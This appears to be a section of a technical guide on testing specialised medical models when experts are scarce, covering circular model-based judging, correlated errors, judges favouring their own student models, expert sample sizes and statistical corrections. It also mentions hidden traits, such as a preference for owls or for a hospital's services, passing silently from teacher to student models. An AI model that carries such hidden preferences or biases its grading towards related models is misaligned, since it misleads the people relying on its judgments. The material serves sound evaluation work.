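Some methods, such as *PolicyAlign*, require the teacher and student to share a base model, and depend on the student learning from an instruction that only the teacher sees. This is close to the design that passed a preference for owls from teacher to student. A developer who uses *PolicyAlign* should include only the professional code in the teacher's prompt, because the student could also learn anything else in it, such as a preference for the hospital's own services.

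## How can a specialised model be tested when experts are few?

Suppose a hospital uses one model to write a specialised model's training data, compare its answers during training, and grade its final test. If the first model wrongly treats ibuprofen as safe with warfarin, it puts that mistake into the training data, prefers answers that repeat it, and gives them full marks in the test. The specialised model scores well, and nothing in the results shows that its advice is dangerous. The test is circular because the same mistakes affect both training and grading.

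It is easy to accidentally judge a specialised model with the same family of models that produced its training data. OpenAI's models were the most common judges in the 134 healthcare studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, and GPT models also wrote or labelled much of the training data described in earlier sections.

### Shared mistakes get full marks

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 general questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

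The researchers then used some of the models to mark the others. A judge passed any wrong answer that it would also have given, so models weaker than the judge looked better than they were. Suppose a student model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, the judge would get 100 of those wrong too, and the two would give the same wrong answer to 60 of them. The judge would then mark those 60 errors as correct. A student that learned from the judge's answers would probably share even more of the judge's errors.

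### When the teacher marks its own student

A judge may also favour the style of a student model it is related to. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer the same 30,000 general requests. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three teachers compare the students.

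The leakage score measures how much a student gains when its own teacher is the judge. A score of 20% could mean that each student won 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other student's teacher. With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the average score was 23.6% for students based on Mistral-7B. The score was lower when the judge was less closely related to the teacher.

| Relationship between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
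|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series | 2.8% |

The effect grew with the share of synthetic data in the training set, and no share was small enough to be safe. It was much smaller (5.2%) when the teacher only chose between answers for DPO. It also depended on the models, since the score was close to zero for GPT-4o paired with Llama.

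Style seems to explain part of the judges' bias towards their own student models. When another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style, one leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it recognises a text is a poor check. Leakage was greater for subjective questions than for mathematics, which is a bad sign for evaluating advice to patients. But the study used general requests and models from 2024, and it did not test medical student models trained by medical teacher models.

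### Would a different judge help?

Newer models show a related bias on medical questions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer the 620 physicians' questions that Feng and colleagues used. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one.

A model can rank its own answer first because that answer is the best, so the researchers compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for the smallest Qwen model.

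The bias was slightly larger when the authors' names were hidden than when they were shown. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. These models were judging their own answers rather than those of students. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear which judges were closer to expert opinion.

*CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models, avoids the problem by excluding any judge from the same company as the model being tested. For a distilled student, it would make sense to exclude judges from the teacher's company too.

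This removes favouritism within a family, but judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the value of a panel as the number of fully independent judges that would provide as much evidence:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges built from five open models had a correlation of about 0.21, which makes them worth 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about 92% of the time on a general test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were worth only 1.4 judges.

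Adding weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok. A panel's effective number therefore measures how much evidence its agreement provides, but a developer still needs trusted labels to measure the panel's accuracy.

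### What a small expert test can establish

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent cases contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence, roughly 3/n. The costs below assume that one physician spends six minutes on each case at $140 an hour.

| Cases with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Cost |
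|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | $420 |
| 100 | 3.0% | $1,400 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $4,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $14,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $42,000 |

A hospital can therefore rule out a model that fails one patient in 20 with relatively few cases, but not one that fails one in 1,000. A single failure among the 300 cases raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. The calculation assumes that physicians notice every failure. If they miss a fifth of them, the limit for 300 cases with no recorded failures is about 1.2%.

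The cases must also be independent. A hospital learns less from ten questions about one patient's record than from ten questions about different patients, because one misunderstanding can spoil all ten answers. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) measures how many answers to questions about medical images a hospital could accept without review while keeping the error rate among them below 20%. Five models answered each question. Under one method, the hospital appeared able to accept 26.9% of the answers when all of them were treated as independent, but only 6.0% when each question was treated as one case. The larger figure was wrong, since the error rate on new questions exceeded the limit.

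Regulators have asked for a related kind of independence. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, developers should keep training and test data independent, taking account of patients and sites that the two sets share. A hospital following them would exclude from the test any patient whose questions are in the training data.

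### Rare dangers need chosen cases

If one question in 500 is about taking a common painkiller with warfarin, a random sample of 300 questions has about a 55% chance of containing none. The model could recommend ibuprofen in response to every such question and still pass, because these errors would add only 0.2 percentage points to its overall failure rate.

The hospital should therefore have a pharmacist write or collect, say, 60 varied questions about warfarin and painkillers. If the model answers them all safely, its failure rate on questions like these is probably below 5%. If it fails six, the hospital has found a serious fault that the random sample would probably have missed.

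The two sets measure different things, so their results shouldn't be averaged. Six failures in 60 chosen cases are a 10% failure rate on a type of question that makes up 0.2% of the total. That adds about one failure per 5,000 questions, or four among 20,000 patients. Whether four is acceptable depends on how badly the advice could hurt those patients, which the failure rate doesn't measure.

Someone has to think of a danger before choosing cases to test for it, but random cases can reveal a common problem that nobody expected.

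### Combining a judge with a few experts

A judge can grade far more answers than experts can, and a small expert sample can correct the judge's average, as with the pharmacists' choices earlier. Suppose a judge marks 4% of 10,000 answers as failures. Experts check another 200 of the model's answers, chosen at random, and find 14 failures (7%). The judge flags eight of the same 200 answers. Six of those are failures and two are not, so it misses eight of the 14 failures the experts found.

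The judge's rate on these 200 answers is 3 points too low, which corrects its 4% to 7%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this kind of estimate, which can be written as

variance = p(1 − p)/N + (d − c²)/n

where p is the judge's failure rate, N the number of answers that only the judge read, and n the number that experts checked. d is the share of checked answers on which the judge and the experts disagree, here 10 in 200, or 0.05. c is the correction, 0.03. The square root of the variance is about 1.6 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3.1 points.

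| Evidence | Estimated failure rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's 10,000 answers, uncorrected | 4% | 0.4 points |
| Experts' 200 answers alone | 7% | 3.5 points |
| Both, with the correction | 7% | 3.1 points |

The uncorrected figure looks the most precise because its margin of error leaves out the judge's mistakes. The corrected figure is only a little more precise than the experts' result alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 260 expert-checked answers instead of 200, so the judge saves about six hours of a physician's time.

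Having the judge grade more answers would barely narrow the margin, but a more accurate judge would narrow it much more. If the judge had missed one failure and raised one false alarm, the margin would be about 1.5 points, the same as from checking around 1,150 answers by hand. If it had missed ten failures and raised four false alarms, the margin would be 3.7 points, and the hospital would do better to ignore the judge or give it less weight.

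Another common correction uses the judge's accuracy on failures and on acceptable answers. The judge here catches 6 of 14 failures and passes 184 of 186 acceptable answers, and working backwards from these rates also gives an estimate of 7%. But the margin of error is about 5.5 points, wider than with the experts alone. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, this method is less precise than adding the average correction.

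### Labels for training or for testing?

Experts who test a model have less time to produce training data. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review from ecology, where experts are also scarce, found that researchers almost never count the cost of test labels. It recommends separate budgets for training and test labels. Training labels can go to the cases the model will learn most from, while test labels should come from a representative sample. Developers should also report how they divided the total.

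In their study of medical image questions, Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared two ways of using the same labels. One used all of them to set the confidence level above which a hospital could accept an answer. The other used half to train a small component that estimates confidence, and the rest to set the level.

With 1,000 labelled questions, the even split raised the share of answers that could be accepted from 6.8% to 37.6% across the five models. With 500, the result depended on the model. For one that already had a good confidence score, using all the labels to set the level allowed 48.7% of answers to be accepted, compared with 5.1% for the even split. With 250 or fewer, neither approach could support a guarantee across all five models.

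This suggests using a larger share of the labels for testing when labels are very scarce. But the researchers used a language model to judge which answers were correct, and they didn't retrain the models that wrote the answers. An error rate of 20% would also be too high for most medical uses.

A hospital could instead start with the failure rate it needs to rule out. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the number of random cases the model must handle without a failure, so ruling out 1% takes 300 cases. If the hospital has 100 hours of pharmacists' time and each case takes six minutes, it could reserve 30 hours for testing on random cases and 10 for testing on chosen ones, leaving 60 for training. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so training on 600 labels instead of 1,000 increases it by only about 29%. If the hospital needs to rule out 0.1%, 100 hours isn't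 enough, and a pharmacist should keep checking the model's answers before patients see them.

Expert hours for testing have to be reserved in advance, because experts can only mark the model's answers after training. Each new version will need marking again. Rubrics written by experts can be reused, but the judge that applies them also needs to be checked.

Choosing between versions also uses up labels. If ten versions each have a true success rate of 80%, and each is tested on a separate set of 200 cases, the best score will on average be more than 4 points too high. Using the same cases for every version reduces this error but doesn't remove it. The final test therefore needs cases that played no part in the choice. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) makes the same point about judges, since shortlisting them, fitting their corrections and choosing between them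 all use labels from one budget.

Cross-validation lets developers use the same preference pairs to train and test a reward model. A developer with 1,000 pairs can train on 800, test on the other 200, and repeat this with new random splits. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) tested this approach on tissue images and language models. After 20 splits, the average score was as steady as one from a single test set as much as 11 times larger. This takes 20 training runs, and the average score measures the training method rather than one finished model. It also doesn't measure how a hospital's patients will fare with the assistant later trained using the reward model.

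### What should the test cover?

Testing for the problems in earlier sections requires at least five kinds of test, and each should compare the specialised model with the model it started from.

| What to test | Cases | Who can mark them |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of ordinary answers | random requests from real work | experts in the field |
| Professional safety | chosen dangers, such as warfarin with ibuprofen, and requests that break professional rules | experts in the field |
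| General refusals | harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound dangerous | an unrelated judge, with people checking a sample |
| Variety | many unrelated requests, with several answers to each | a program, then a person |
| Traits from the teacher | open questions about money, law, politics and personal problems | an unrelated judge, then a person |

Only the first two need the field's own experts, so a hospital can reserve its pharmacists for those. To judge quality, experts can compare answers from the old and new models without knowing which is which. They can also rate each answer for harm, because the preferred answer may not be safe.

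Someone should read a sample of the replies to check for refusals, since a program that looks for set phrases can miscount them. Replies to the harmless requests show whether the model has become too cautious.

For variety, a program can count how often answers to unrelated questions begin the same way.

Inherited traits are the hardest to test for because nobody knows in advance what to ask. The hospital should test with the system prompt it uses every day, since some traits appeared only with the prompt used in training. It should also ask each question many times. A trait that appears in 1% of answers has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 answers, and collecting them takes no pharmacist's time.
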